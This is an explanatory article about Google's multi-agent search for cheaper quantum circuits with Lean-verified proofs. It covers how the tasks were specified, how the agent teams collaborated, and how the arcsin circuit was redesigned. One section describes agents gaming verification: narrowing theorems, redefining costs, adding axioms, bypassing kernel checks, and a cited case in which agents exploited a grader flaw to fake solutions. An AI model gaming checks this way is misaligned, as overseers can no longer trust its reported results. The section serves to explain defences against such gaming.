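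A worst case isn't useful for the loop above, which could in principle repeat a million times, but the library can calculate an expected cost for such programs. The user assigns a cost to each basic instruction, and the library multiplies it by the probability that the program reaches that instruction. If each Hadamard has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the first round adds 1, the second adds ½ because the program reaches it half the time, the third adds ¼, and so on, for a total of 2. The sum is usually less simple for more complicated loops, but the library includes a proved rule that the cost is at most the cost of one round times the expected number of rounds.

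*Quantum Weakest Preconditions Revisited* (2026) extends the backward method to expected running times. Since a running time can exceed 1, it uses operators without the upper bound that quantum conditions have. Google's library instead calculates expected cost forwards, following the state through the program.

Of the five published results, only the search programs use expected cost, and their bounds describe how that cost changes as the list grows. The arcsin routine and the simulations have a fixed size, and their proved cost is a specific whole number.

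### What researchers write and what agents supply

A specification is a Lean file with gaps. Wherever something is missing, the file has the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an absent definition or proof. The fusion specification is a good example. Researchers wrote these parts:

- **The system.** There are 218 electrons and one fast particle, moving among 216 fixed protons. Each electron has three momentum coordinates of 6 qubits and the fast particle has three of 8 qubits, which makes 3,948 qubits. The file also defines the Hamiltonian H.
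- **The correctness theorem.** Some reversible operation W must reproduce the true time evolution e^(−iHt) with an error of at most 0.01 and return all ancillas to 0. The submitted program, compiled down to Clifford gates, T gates and measurements, must act as W whenever its ancillas start at 0.
- **The cost.** This is the total Q·T of all 500 runs, 50 for each of ten durations.

The agents fill in the number of ancillas, the circuit, its claimed cost, and the proofs of correctness and cost. The file contains no hint of how the circuit should work.

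The correctness theorem is demanding because the circuit must work for every arrangement of the protons, all ten durations, every way of dividing the electrons between the two spin directions, and every electron state that physics allows. An error of 0.01 in the final state can change the probability of any measurement result by at most one percentage point. The specification also introduces W, which splits the proof into two parts. The agents can use ordinary mathematics to show that W is close to the true evolution, and then use the program logic to show that the circuit carries out W.

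For the best fusion circuit, the total gate count over 500 runs is 229,357,900,876,653,900. Dividing by 500 gives the published figure of 4.59 × 10¹⁴. An exact count is unusual, because earlier resource estimates usually come from formulas and rounded parameters.

Researchers also decide how much freedom the agents have. The fusion specification covers only electron states that obey the Pauli exclusion principle, and the agents found a large saving that depends on this restriction. The photochemistry specification covers every input state, including physically impossible ones, because the baseline does. Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't optimize beyond what the specification permits. A specification that permits too much is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

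### Earlier systems, and what is new

In 2019, *Formal Verification of Quantum Algorithms Using Quantum Hoare Logic* presented a system now known as QHLProver, built in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and used it to verify Grover's search algorithm. To its creators' knowledge, it was the first Hoare logic for quantum programs in any proof assistant. The logic had no separate classical variables. Feng and Ying added these to the theory and used the result to verify all of Shor's factoring algorithm, including its classical steps. *Local Reasoning about Probabilistic Behaviour for Classical–Quantum Programs* (2023) embedded a related logic in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq.

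The table compares Google's library with four other systems. The entries on resource bounds for those four follow Zhang and colleagues' survey.

| System | Proof assistant | Main use so far | Resource bounds proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQIR | Rocq | Known algorithms, including Shor's | Gates and qubits of one circuit |
| CoqQ | Rocq | Known algorithms | None |
| QEDIA | Lean | Eleven known programs | None |
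| Lean-QuantumAlg | Lean | Nine known algorithms | Gates, qubits, quantum time and classical operations of a complete run |
| Google's library | Lean | Searching for new programs | Gates and qubits, or expected cost |

QEDIA and Lean-QuantumAlg both appeared in October 2026, a few weeks before Google's paper. QEDIA is the more similar of the two to Google's work. It formalizes *A Practical Quantum Hoare Logic with Classical Variables, I* (2024), which builds on Feng and Ying's logic. Each condition in this later logic pairs an ordinary formula about the classical variables with a quantum condition. QEDIA also handles arrays of qubits with names and indices, which Google's single register does not. AI agents wrote QEDIA's library and proofs under human supervision.

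Zhang and colleagues focused on how much a human still has to read. Their agents proved correct a version of the quantum attack on RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, in a development of 192,975 lines. To know what the final theorem means, a reviewer who already trusts the shared framework needs to read about 830 lines (0.43%), while someone who trusts only Lean and Mathlib would have to read about 4,400. Their resource bounds also include repeated runs and classical processing, which makes them more complete than Google's simulation specifications, which leave out steps such as preparing the initial state.

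Earlier systems also proved gate counts, SQIR for Shor's algorithm and Qbricks for the circuits it verified. Google's library adds expected costs for programs whose loops depend on measurements, which neither system covers, according to Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The larger novelty is that Google's specifications leave the algorithm open and treat the proved cost as a score to improve. In the other systems, people or agents started from an algorithm that experts already knew and proved that it worked.

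This kind of search needs a new proof every time the circuit changes, which would have been impractical with earlier methods. *Qafny* (Li, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2024) reports that four experienced researchers took two years to verify Shor's algorithm.

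## How were the agent teams organised, and what did working together add?

A search could go through dozens of circuits, each with its own proof, and Shirobokov and colleagues left both the designs and the proofs to the agents. A run went roughly like this:

1. A researcher writes the specification and freezes it, so that every team works on exactly the same problem.
2. The researcher launches a team with a general prompt to lower the cost. The prompt contains no ideas about the particular problem.
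3. The agents look for a better program. They can derive formulas in ordinary language, simulate small cases, run numerical optimisers or send jobs to a remote computing cluster.
4. They write the program and its proofs in Lean. When Lean rejects a step, the agents use the error message to repair the proof or change the program.
5. The verifier rechecks the finished submission outside the agents' workspace.
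6. If the submission passes and saves enough, it becomes the new record, and any team can continue from it.

A bad idea usually shows up in the fourth step. For example, if a circuit fails to clear an ancilla, the agents get stuck trying to prove that the ancilla ends at 0. They then have to find out whether the proof is clumsy or the circuit is wrong.

All the large runs used Gemini 4 Carbon, but each researcher ran a separate team and chose its software, prompts and division of labour. The teams ranged from a single agent that kept reworking one candidate to hierarchies in which some agents designed subroutines, some analysed approximation errors and others wrote Lean proofs.

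Other research systems usually fix the search method in advance. One example is AlphaEvolve, which builds new candidate algorithms from the highest-scoring ones, according to *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind article based on interviews with the company's own researchers. In the quantum project, researchers shared only the specification, the verifier and the general workflow, so they could try different approaches side by side. However, Shirobokov and colleagues do not compare the set-ups, so their results don't show whether a hierarchy of specialists did better than one agent.

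### The wiki and the conferences

One of the two ways teams shared their work was through a wiki, a version-controlled repository with a directory for each problem. Each directory held the best verified solution so far, reusable pieces of Lean proof, and notes that classed ideas as verified, promising or dead ends. The verifier checked the solutions and Lean files, but the notes were summaries that had only been reviewed, so they could be wrong.

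A new solution normally has to lower the cost by at least 5% to enter the wiki. Without this threshold, the other teams would spend much of their time adapting to small updates. For problems with an established solution, a team can also replace the record with a version whose Lean code is at least 20% shorter, as long as the cost falls too. Shorter code helps because proofs grow as circuits become more elaborate, and a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Shorter files also compile faster.

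Sharing dead ends is useful because an agent starting afresh may well try the same thing again. The notes therefore record a specific obstacle, such as a numerical counterexample or a proved lemma. In one case, two proposals from other teams were stopped by a note containing a proof that a shortcut could not work. Teams also shared useful pieces of proof. One team proved some helper lemmas, a second imported them, and a third reused them in its fusion circuit.

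The other channel was a conference held every four hours on a shared forum, where agents from different teams asked questions, criticised claims and suggested constructions for other teams to try. The rules encouraged direct replies instead of status reports, because agents on unstructured message boards tend to broadcast without answering one another. Agents could share ideas without a proof, but an idea did not count until a team had proved it and published the result in the wiki.

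This sort of exchange was fairly new. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (March 2026) describes earlier automated research systems as either single agents or sets of agents that had fixed roles and did not communicate with each other.

Sharing on this scale also depends on the proofs. A team that imports a thousand lines of someone else's code would normally have to review them first, but here it could rely on the verifier and build on the code straight away.

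### How one idea moved between teams

Shirobokov and colleagues trace in detail one exchange from the fusion program, about a shared register of ancillas that different subroutines borrow in turn. Over five successive wiki records, Teams 2 and 3 reduced the register from 288 qubits to 231, with criticism from Team 1 at the conferences. Later records reduced it to 210.

This is a clear example of ideas passing between teams, but it contributed very little to the result. The fusion program needs 3,948 qubits just to represent the particles, so with a 288-qubit register it had at least 4,236. Removing 78 of them lowers Q by at most 1.8%, and Q·T by the same percentage if the number of T gates stays the same, whereas the total improvement was 11.8-fold. The five records must also have included other changes, because shrinking the register from 288 to 231 qubits saves less than 1.5% of the total,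 too little to pass the 5% threshold even once.

The photochemistry program is a better case for collaboration. Seven teams took part, and after Team 1's initial run the record passed from one team to another eight times. The largest single improvement cut the cost by 34%. Team 1 proposed the idea at a conference, and Team 2 refined it and proved it worked. Another important improvement came from a similar exchange. The final circuit combines techniques from three teams and replaces intermediate improvements from others.

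### How much of the gain came from other teams?

Shirobokov and colleagues classified every verified gain in the three scientific simulations by where the new idea came from. On average, 61% of the reduction came from ideas within the team that made the improvement, 15% from other teams' wiki entries or Lean files, and 24% from conferences, though the shares varied widely.

| Simulation | From within the team | From other teams | Total gain in Q·T |
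|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 87% | 13% | 11.8-fold |
| Photochemistry | about 59% | about 41% | 8.22-fold |
| Enzyme | 37% | 63% | 2.49-fold |

The photochemistry shares are calculated here from the other two and the average.

The percentages are shares of the reduction measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose one idea halves the resources a program needs from 100 units to 50, and a second halves them again to 25. On a logarithmic scale each idea gets half the credit, whereas subtraction would give the first idea two thirds (50 of the 75 units saved) only because it came first. If a program's needs fell to a quarter and its ideas divided in the average proportions, the teams' own ideas would account for a factor of about 2.33 and ideas from elsewhere for about 1.72, which multiply to give 4. On the same scale, the 34% cut in photochemistry is about a fifth of the total reduction from the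 baseline to the final circuit.

The last column of the table gives the total gain from the baseline to the end of the search, but the shares cover only the period after both the wiki and the conferences were active on a problem. The shares leave out anything a team found before then, which could hardly have come from a conference, so it would be wrong to say that other teams supplied 13% of the 11.8-fold fusion gain.

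The average also gives each simulation the same weight. The share from cross-team ideas was highest in the enzyme program, which improved least, and lowest in the fusion program, which improved most. One idea accounts for most of the saving in both programs, so the difference is hard to explain by a single big idea leaving less for collaboration to add. With only three cases, the pattern may be chance.

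### Would isolated teams have done worse?

Shirobokov and colleagues conclude that their best solutions came from collaboration between teams. This is well supported as an account of what happened, because the wiki lists the teams credited for each record and the conference posts show who suggested what.

Whether the teams needed each other is much less clear. Team 1 might have proved its own photochemistry idea a few hours later, and Team 2 might have found the same idea, or a better one, without the conference. The classification was made after the fact and includes no runs in which teams worked in isolation, so it can't settle this. It also involves judgement, and Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that credit is often hard to separate when one proof combines ideas from several places.

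The method could understate the value of sharing. If a team improves another team's circuit with an idea of its own, the idea counts as internal, even though the team might never have reached that circuit alone. A note about a dead end may save days of work, but it gets no credit because it doesn't improve any circuit.

The percentages could also overstate the benefit of sharing. An idea from a conference gets full credit even if the team would soon have had it anyway. Some credited gains also didn't last, such as one marked drop in the resources the fusion program needs, which came from a change that is absent from the final circuit. The percentages also can't capture a possible drawback of sharing, which is that fewer teams may explore a completely different design when every new team can start from the same best solution.

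A proper test would give several teams the same model, specification and computing budget, let half of them communicate and compare the best results. It should also include one team with the whole group's budget, because the best of seven teams' attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if the teams never communicate. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly requires that runs used to support causal claims match in their models, inputs, computing, time, rules for human intervention and stopping conditions.

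Google's teams shared a model and a specification, but Shirobokov and colleagues do not report how much computing the teams used, how many agents each had, or how long the runs lasted. The only hint about time is a traced exchange on the fusion program, which spanned two conference sessions four hours apart. Without these figures, it is impossible to say what one team with seven times the resources might have achieved.

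### What controlled comparisons have found

This objection matters because teams of agents don't reliably beat single agents under equal conditions. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a three-role team while holding the total number of model calls fixed. An evolutionary tuning method raised the single agent's score by 0.097 and the team's by 0.112. The 0.015 difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). When the team could use two to three times as much computing, the two tied at 0.739.

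*LLM-IDEA* (2026) appears to show the opposite. It compared a group of five Gemini agents with a single agent that had the same model and tools. They had to work out a force law layer by layer in runs of 20 minutes. The group won all eight comparisons, with a score of 3 against 1, but it made between 92 and 169 model calls per run, while the single agent made between 10 and 14. The score also exaggerates the difference because it counts only consecutive correct layers. The single agent missed the second layer, so its score stopped at 1 even though it got two later layers right. In total, the group solved four of the six layers and the single agent solved three.

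The group may still be the better choice for someone with plenty of computing power and little time, because several agents can work at once and a single agent can't always use the same budget within 20 minutes. But the result doesn't separate the benefit of talking from the benefit of making many more calls.

Whether extra agents help also depends on the type of task. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compared five ways of arranging agents, with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Extra agents could help greatly on tasks that divide into parallel parts, but often added little or made things worse when each step depended on the one before. Fortune (2025), apparently reporting on the same study, puts the number of controlled experiments at 180.

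Designing a quantum circuit has elements of both. One team can shrink a lookup table while another improves the arithmetic, and either saving lowers the total. But the pieces have to fit into one circuit and share one pool of ancillas, and a change in how the circuit represents the problem can make earlier savings irrelevant. In Google's set-up, unlike in many groups of agents, an error in one team's proof can't enter the wiki and mislead the rest. That could make collaboration more productive here than in the controlled studies, though nobody has measured it.

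*PACE* (2026) tries to separate the effects of coordination, repeated sampling and longer thinking. It lists reported advantages of multi-agent systems as untested hypotheses if they come from a single benchmark, lack a comparison with non-communicating agents that have the same tools, or fall outside its comparisons with matched resources. Google's attribution figures include no comparison with non-communicating agents, so by that standard the benefit of the conferences is still an untested hypothesis. The proofs of the circuits hold regardless of how the agents found them.

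### What people still did

Researchers chose the five problems, the baselines and how to measure the resources each circuit used. They wrote the specifications, set up the teams and revised a specification when it turned out to contain a loophole. After the agents had finished, people worked out why the new circuits needed fewer resources. 凤凰网 adds that they supervised the agents' progress. According to Shirobokov and colleagues, they did not suggest ideas or steer the research during a run, although the workflow would allow both.

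The agents were less independent than the general prompts can make them sound, because Shirobokov and colleagues put their knowledge of each field into the specifications. They limited the electron states in the fusion problem. In the enzyme problem, they fixed how the Hamiltonian breaks down into terms, so the agents could improve only the circuit. For arcsin, they also planned the order of the search, having the agents start with circuits that an ordinary computer can test quickly and then telling them to continue in Lean.

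These choices drew on the expertise of the paper's 25 authors, who include Nicholas Rubin and Guang Hao Low, first authors on the published fusion and enzyme studies behind two of the baselines. Few other groups could write specifications with the same knowledge of where the earlier algorithms were wasteful and which assumptions were safe to change.

In *Conjecture Machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva predicts that scientists will spend less time carrying out research and more time directing it, starting the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight. In most fields, ideas would then queue for slow and expensive experiments. Google DeepMind treats mathematics and computer science as exceptions because a computer can check a proof. This was true of the quantum project, so much of the work left for people was deciding exactly what the agents should prove before the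 search began.

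## How were faulty claims caught, and what can a proof not check?

The agents were trying to lower a number, and could do so by finding either a better circuit or a gap in the check that produces the number. A gap is often easier to find, and a search that tries many variations may run into one even if the model has nothing like an intention to cheat.

Suppose the task is to write the AND of two qubits into a clean ancilla, which takes one Toffoli gate, or four T gates. An agent that can edit every file could report a cost of zero in at least three ways:

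- It could narrow the theorem to inputs whose first qubit is 0. The AND is then always 0, so an empty circuit is correct.
- It could change the definition of the T count so that a Toffoli adds nothing.
- It could add an axiom stating that the empty circuit computes the AND.

Lean would accept all three proofs because every step follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. Shirobokov and colleagues also had to account for agents that switch off kernel checks in their own workspace or misreport costs.

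*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), a study of tools for AI theorem proving, reports that agents sometimes try to fake success even when a proof assistant checks their work. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes a larger case from a separate Google DeepMind experiment. Researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean and told them not to cheat. The agents had properly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the grading program, which checked whether the text of each theorem had changed but not whether its meaning had. Accepted solutions went into a library that every agent could read, and 27 minutes later the program had accepted solutions to all the remaining problems.

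Those agents ran on an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had a different grader, so the case is weak evidence of how often the quantum teams tried anything similar. But the quantum teams also built on one another's files, so a false proof in their wiki could have spread in the same way.

### Three conditions for a valid result

Google's verifier uses Lean's *Comparator*, a program that Lean's developers wrote for competitions in which AI systems submit mathematical proofs. A submission passes only if it meets three conditions:

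1. Every target theorem matches the frozen specification, and so does every definition that the theorem uses, directly or indirectly.
2. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.
3. The cost in the proved theorem works out to the cost that the agents claim.

Comparing the definitions as well as the theorems rules out the narrowed AND theorem and the altered T count. It should also stop the trick from the conjecture experiment, because Comparator compares compiled statements, where the meaning of every symbol is already fixed.

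The standard axioms are ordinary mathematical principles. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and the axiom of choice lets them pick an object from any nonempty collection. Lean turns every remaining "sorry" into an axiom, so a gap in a minor lemma shows up even if the final theorem looks complete.

The limit on axioms affects calculations too. To speed up a long calculation, Lean can run it as compiled code and accept the answer, but the proof then depends on an extra axiom, so the verifier rejects it. An agent therefore can't run the arcsin routine on all 16,777,217 permitted inputs in compiled code and submit the result as a proof.

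The condition on cost is necessary because the agents supply the claimed cost themselves. Without it, an agent could define the claimed cost as "whatever this circuit costs", prove the theorem in one line and report any number. The verifier therefore requires the cost expression in the theorem to reduce to the reported figure, which is 436,509,499,221 for the enzyme circuit.

Lean's documentation for Comparator warns that many tasks with blanks of this kind can be gamed, and that their solutions always need a further check, perhaps by a person. In its example, a task asks whether a conjecture is true or false. A solver can fill the blank with the conjecture itself, then prove only that the conjecture is true if and only if it is true. Google's specifications also leave the number of ancillas and the whole circuit blank. The only protection against a useless circuit is a correctness theorem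 that no such circuit can satisfy.

A Lean file can also run arbitrary code while it compiles, so a hostile submission could try to tamper with the verifier. Comparator compiles each submission in a sandbox, exports the finished proof and rechecks it with the kernel outside the sandbox. The Lean reference manual recommends this procedure for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, and it puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

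Even then, the manual notes that besides the kernel and the specification, users must trust that Lean's logic is sound and that Comparator and its sandbox work. They can guard against kernel bugs by adding a second, independently written kernel, so that a bug would have to affect both to let a faulty proof through.

### What the verifier caught and what it missed

In Google's project, the verifier rejected broken proofs, including some candidates that had bypassed the Lean checks in the agents' workspace. Criticism at the conferences exposed wrong estimates, such as savings that came only from an agent's own script, which had miscounted. Wrong estimates could waste a team's time but couldn't become results.

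Other claims had valid proofs but relied on loopholes in the specifications. One took advantage of how a specification counted Toffoli gates, without improving the circuit. Shirobokov and colleagues don't describe it in detail, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a specification counts a Toffoli as four T gates and a controlled swap, which exchanges two qubits if a third is 1, as none. A controlled swap followed by a controlled-NOT can write an AND into a clean ancilla, just as a Toffoli does. An agent could replace Toffolis this way throughout the circuit and report almost no T gates. The proof would be correct, but the circuit would be no better, because building a controlled swap also takes T gates.

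The verifier can't catch this, because the submission meets the specification. Researchers and agent teams had to notice that something was wrong and revise the specification. The published specifications for the three simulations leave less room for such tricks, because they require every Toffoli to be written as Clifford and T gates, and the correctness proof covers the circuit at that level.

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes another system built around Comparator, in which a separate AI reviewer looks for misread problems and for solutions that pass the test without doing the task. Comparator confirms only that the proof matches the stated theorem.

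Shirobokov and colleagues write that researchers need to review only the specification before a run and can then trust any solution that passes. The Toffoli loophole shows that such a review can miss a mistake, and that a suspiciously good result from an agent may reveal it. The paper doesn't report how many loopholes were found or how long each one lasted, so the chance that another remains is hard to judge, though outside experts can look for one in the public repository.

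### How a circuit with no gates could have won

The enzyme specification shows how easily a reasonable-sounding task can have a worthless solution. The circuit has to find energies. It ends with a measurement of b qubits, which gives a whole number y, and a formula converts that number into an energy estimate:

estimate = E₀ff + s × |cos(πy/2ᵇ)|

The agents choose the fixed numbers E₀ff (an energy offset) and s (a scale) along with the circuit, because different versions of phase estimation need different values.

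If s is 0, the estimate is E₀ff whatever the measurement gives. Suppose the specification had required only the ground-state energy, the lowest energy of H, to within 0.001 hartree. (A hartree is a unit of energy equal to about 27.2 electronvolts.) An agent could have set E₀ff to that energy and submitted a circuit with no gates. The theorem would have been true and Q·T would have been zero. If the specification had allowed E₀ff to be defined as "the lowest energy of H", the agent wouldn't even have needed to know the number.

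The actual specification requires one circuit and one formula to work for every energy state up to 0.1 hartree above the ground state, with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.001 hartree. For states above this window, the estimates don't have to match the exact energy, but their root-mean-square shortfall below the top of the window must be at most 0.001 hartree.

A circuit with no gates treats every state alike. If it always outputs the ground-state energy, it is 0.1 hartree too low for states at or above the top of the window, which is a hundred times the tolerance. If it outputs the energy in the middle, it is off by 0.05 hartree at both ends. Choosing at random between the two ends gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.071 hartree at each end. A single answer can be within tolerance at both ends only if the window is no wider than twice the tolerance, or 0.002 hartree, and the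 real window is fifty times that width.

The condition on higher states also rules out a less obvious shortcut. Measuring the electrons' total spin is much easier than finding their energy, so a circuit could measure the spin and look up a stored energy for it. But many states far above the window have the same spin as a state inside it, and the circuit would report a low energy for them, which the condition forbids.

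This protection takes very little extra work. Extending the published ground-state calculation to the whole window raises its cost by only 0.85%.

### Is it the right physics?

Lean can prove that a circuit simulates the Hamiltonian H, but not that H describes a real enzyme. For the photochemistry program, the published study didn't state the masses of the nuclei, so Google's researchers calculated them from standard atomic masses. If they had mistyped one, the agents could still have produced a valid proof about a slightly different molecule.

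The enzyme model involves larger simplifications. It includes only 63 of the enzyme's electrons, in 58 of its orbitals, and replaces their exact interactions with a compact approximation. The proved error of 0.001 hartree is relative to this simplified model. A numerical comparison outside the proof suggests that the approximation changes the relevant energy by about 0.00028 hartree.

The missing orbitals matter more, because chemists want to know which of the enzyme's spin states has the lowest energy, and two of the candidates are less than 0.001 hartree apart. Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the missing orbitals is larger than this gap, so although ordinary computers can already calculate the 58-orbital model's energies accurately, the results don't show which state is lowest. Running the new circuit perfectly wouldn't show it either. The model is still useful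 as a standard benchmark, and Shirobokov and colleagues expect the circuit improvements to carry over to the larger models that chemists need.

### Is the comparison fair?

The proofs cover the new programs, but the baseline figures come from published formulas, tables and the researchers' own calculations. A gain such as 2.49-fold therefore compares a proved number with an unproved one. The baseline figure could be outdated, contain an arithmetic mistake or apply to a slightly different problem, and Lean wouldn't detect any of this.

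These choices can change the reported gain considerably. Shirobokov and colleagues note that a recent square-root circuit could reduce the arcsin baseline by up to a factor of three, which would cut the gain from 290-fold to roughly 100-fold. In photochemistry, the baseline has the advantage because its published error guarantee is looser than the one the new circuit had to meet.

### Can anyone write the circuit down?

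A proof can show that something exists without producing it. Among 367 people, at least two must share a birthday, but this doesn't identify them. The photochemistry proof uses this kind of reasoning for part of its circuit.

That circuit has 3,326,848 rotations that turn its walk steps into the correct evolution in time. Each rotation needs a particular angle and a string of Clifford and T gates that approximates the rotation. The proof shows that suitable angles and strings exist, but nobody has computed the angles for a circuit this long. The axiom of choice lets a Lean definition use such objects without listing them, so the submission passes the verifier even though no one can yet write out every gate.

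The T count is still reliable, because the proof's bound on the number of T gates in the strings doesn't depend on the angles. The strings account for 76 of the roughly 30,200 T gates in each walk step, or about 0.25%, so even a large error in their count would hardly change the total.

Shirobokov and colleagues cite a method that computes the angles in time polynomial in the number of walk steps, but a polynomial running time can still be too long in practice. If the work grew with the square of the number of steps, it would take about 10¹³ operations, or a few hours at a billion operations per second. If it grew with the cube, it would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or more than a thousand years at that speed, and would require a very large computer or a better method.

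The baseline has the same problem with nearly nine million walk steps, so the comparison between the two circuits isn't biased in favour of the new one. But an ordinary computer would have to find all the missing angles before anyone could run the new simulation.

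## How did the arcsin routine become 290 times cheaper?

Many quantum algorithms compute a number in a register and then have to convert it into an amplitude. Suppose the register holds y = 0.6 and the next step requires a qubit in the state 0.8|0⟩ + 0.6|1⟩. A rotation produces this state if its angle θ satisfies sin θ = 0.6, which makes θ about 0.6435 radians. The register usually holds many values of y in superposition, so programmers can't calculate the angle beforehand. The circuit therefore computes θ = arcsin(y) in a second register, and each bit of θ controls a rotation by a fixed angle.

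Algorithms for solving systems of linear equations do this, and so do methods for loading a probability distribution into a quantum state. According to Shirobokov and colleagues, computing the arcsin often accounts for most of the T gates.

In their version of the task, the input and output are 25-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, one for the whole part and 23 after the binary point. The step between neighbouring numbers is 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. For each of the 16,777,217 inputs from −1 to 1, the answer can differ from the true arcsin by at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, just over one step. Rounding to the nearest step can account for almost half of this allowed error. The circuit must add its answer to the number b already in the output register, leave the input y unchanged and return all ancillas to 0.

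Arcsin is difficult to approximate near 1 and −1, where its curve becomes infinitely steep. At y = 1 the answer is π/2, and lowering y by one input step lowers the answer by about 2⁻¹¹, or 4,096 output steps. A polynomial with only a few terms can't bend that sharply, and each extra term requires another multiplication.

### The 2018 baseline

Häner, Roetteler and Svore (2018), in *Optimizing Quantum Circuits for Arithmetic*, avoided the steep ends with a trick from Cephes, a mathematical library for ordinary computers. A polynomial works well between −0.5 and 0.5. For larger y, their circuit uses the identity

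arcsin(y) = π/2 − 2 arcsin(√((1 − y)/2)).

For y = 0.98, the square root is √0.01 = 0.1. The circuit then needs only arcsin(0.1), which is about 0.1002, and gets 1.5708 − 0.2003 = 1.3705.

The drawback is the square root. The circuit finds √z by computing 1/√z and multiplying it by z. It computes 1/√z with Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess x with x(1.5 − zx²/2). Each round takes five multiplications, two of them only to erase intermediate results. Like any branch of a quantum program, the square root runs even for inputs that don't need it.

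Shirobokov and colleagues used the version with 35-bit numbers, three rounds of Newton's method and a polynomial of degree 3. They calculated from the 2018 formulas that the square root needs 302,144 T gates and the polynomial 138,432, for a total of 440,576. Qubit use also peaks during the square root, at 245. Multiplying the peak number of qubits by the total number of T gates gives a Q·T of 1.08 × 10⁸.

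### Circuits that an ordinary computer can test

Unlike the three scientific simulations, an arcsin circuit can be built entirely from gates that an ordinary computer can follow. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, describe these "kickmix" circuits in detail. They contain four kinds of instruction:

- Reversible logic, such as the controlled-NOT and the Toffoli, changes one string of bits into another.
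- Phase gates leave the bits alone and change only the phase of the amplitude.
- Measurements erase ancillas, as in the method for clearing an AND.
- Operations on ordinary bits allow the circuit to apply a correction only after a particular measurement outcome.

None of these instructions turns a single bit string into a superposition of several. For a 100-qubit circuit, the simulator therefore only needs to track 100 bits, a phase and the measurement outcomes, instead of 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes.

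Tests on single strings are also evidence about superpositions, because a quantum circuit acts on each part of a superposition as it would on that part alone. If the output bits and the phase are right for every input string, they are right for every superposition. The tests must check the phase because a circuit that omits the sign correction after a measurement could still produce all the right bits. The simulator picks each measurement outcome at random, so the missing correction shows up as a wrong sign in about half the tests where the ancilla held a 1.

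Khattar and colleagues' simulator executes 60 billion instructions per second on one processor core, fast enough to run a circuit of 10,000 gates on all 16.8 million values of y in about three seconds. Testing all of the roughly 2⁵⁰ combinations of y and the starting number b would take the same core about six years, so tests that vary both have to use a sample.

Testing a sample of inputs can miss rare failures. If a circuit passes 102,400 random tests, Khattar and colleagues can rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with near certainty, provided the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in the real algorithm. But by their bound, even a 0.1% failure rate could change the probability of a later measurement result by up to six percentage points. A Lean proof removes this uncertainty because it covers all input combinations.

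### From testing to proof

The agents started with kickmix circuits because a test takes seconds and a proof takes much longer. Other groups had already shown that agents can find compact arithmetic circuits this way. The agents then searched in Lean, starting from the kickmix result, and could use any Clifford or T gate.

| Stage | Qubits | T gates | Q·T | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
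| 2018 baseline | 245 | 440,576 | 1.08 × 10⁸ | – |
| Search with kickmix tests | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 | 217-fold |
| Search in Lean, still with kickmix gates | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 | 260-fold |
| Search in Lean, with other gates | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 | 292-fold |

The agents achieved a 260-fold reduction in Q·T using only gates that kickmix allows. The wider gate set lowered Q·T by a further 11%, which brought the reduction to the published 290-fold. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a better arithmetic design, which conventional tests could have checked.

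Lean's contribution to the third row is less clear. The agents were writing proofs by then, but the circuits could still have been translated into kickmix form and tested. A longer kickmix search might have found the same 17% reduction, and Shirobokov and colleagues don't report a run that would show whether it could.

### How the new circuit works

The new design has no square root. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 440 intervals and uses a separate quadratic on each:

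1. Since arcsin(−y) = −arcsin(y), the circuit works with |y| and adjusts the sign of the output.
2. It adds |y| itself to the output and approximates only the remainder, arcsin(|y|) − |y|. For |y| = 0.1 the remainder is just 0.00017, and it never exceeds 0.571.
3. It finds the interval that contains |y| and the position t within that interval.
4. It looks up three coefficients, A, B and C, for the interval.
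5. It adds A + Bt + Ct² to the output.
6. It clears the ancillas and restores y.

The intervals become narrower towards 1, with widths roughly proportional to their distance from it. This works because, at a small distance d from 1, the arcsin is close to π/2 − √(2d), and a square root has the same shape at every scale. The curve from d = 0.001 to 0.002 is a shrunken copy of the curve from 0.01 to 0.02, so a quadratic that fits the larger stretch also fits the smaller one after rescaling, with a smaller error. The intervals can stop shrinking eventually because the closest input below 1 is 2⁻²³ away, and the circuit handles |y| = 1 separately.

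This spacing also makes the right interval easy to find. Suppose 1 − |y| is 0.0001011… in binary. It has three zeros after the point, so it is between 1/16 and 1/8. The circuit counts these zeros and shifts them out with controlled swaps. The leading bits of the shifted number then identify the interval within that range.

Häner and colleagues also described a way to use many intervals, but their circuit compares the input with the boundary of each one. The comparisons take 4n Toffolis per interval for n-bit numbers, or 44,000 for 440 intervals and 25 bits. The kickmix version of the new circuit uses 1,038 Toffolis in total.

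The qubit count is low because the circuit reuses most of its workspace. Of the 100 qubits, 50 hold the input and output. The other 50 can't hold all the coefficients and intermediate results at once, so the circuit first looks up the 19 high bits of A, adds them to the output and erases them. It then uses the freed qubits for t² and more coefficient bits. The nine-bit interval number needs only two ancillas of its own, because six of its bits are already part of the shifted number and a seventh takes the place of a bit of |y| that the circuit can recompute later.

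### Two products for six T gates

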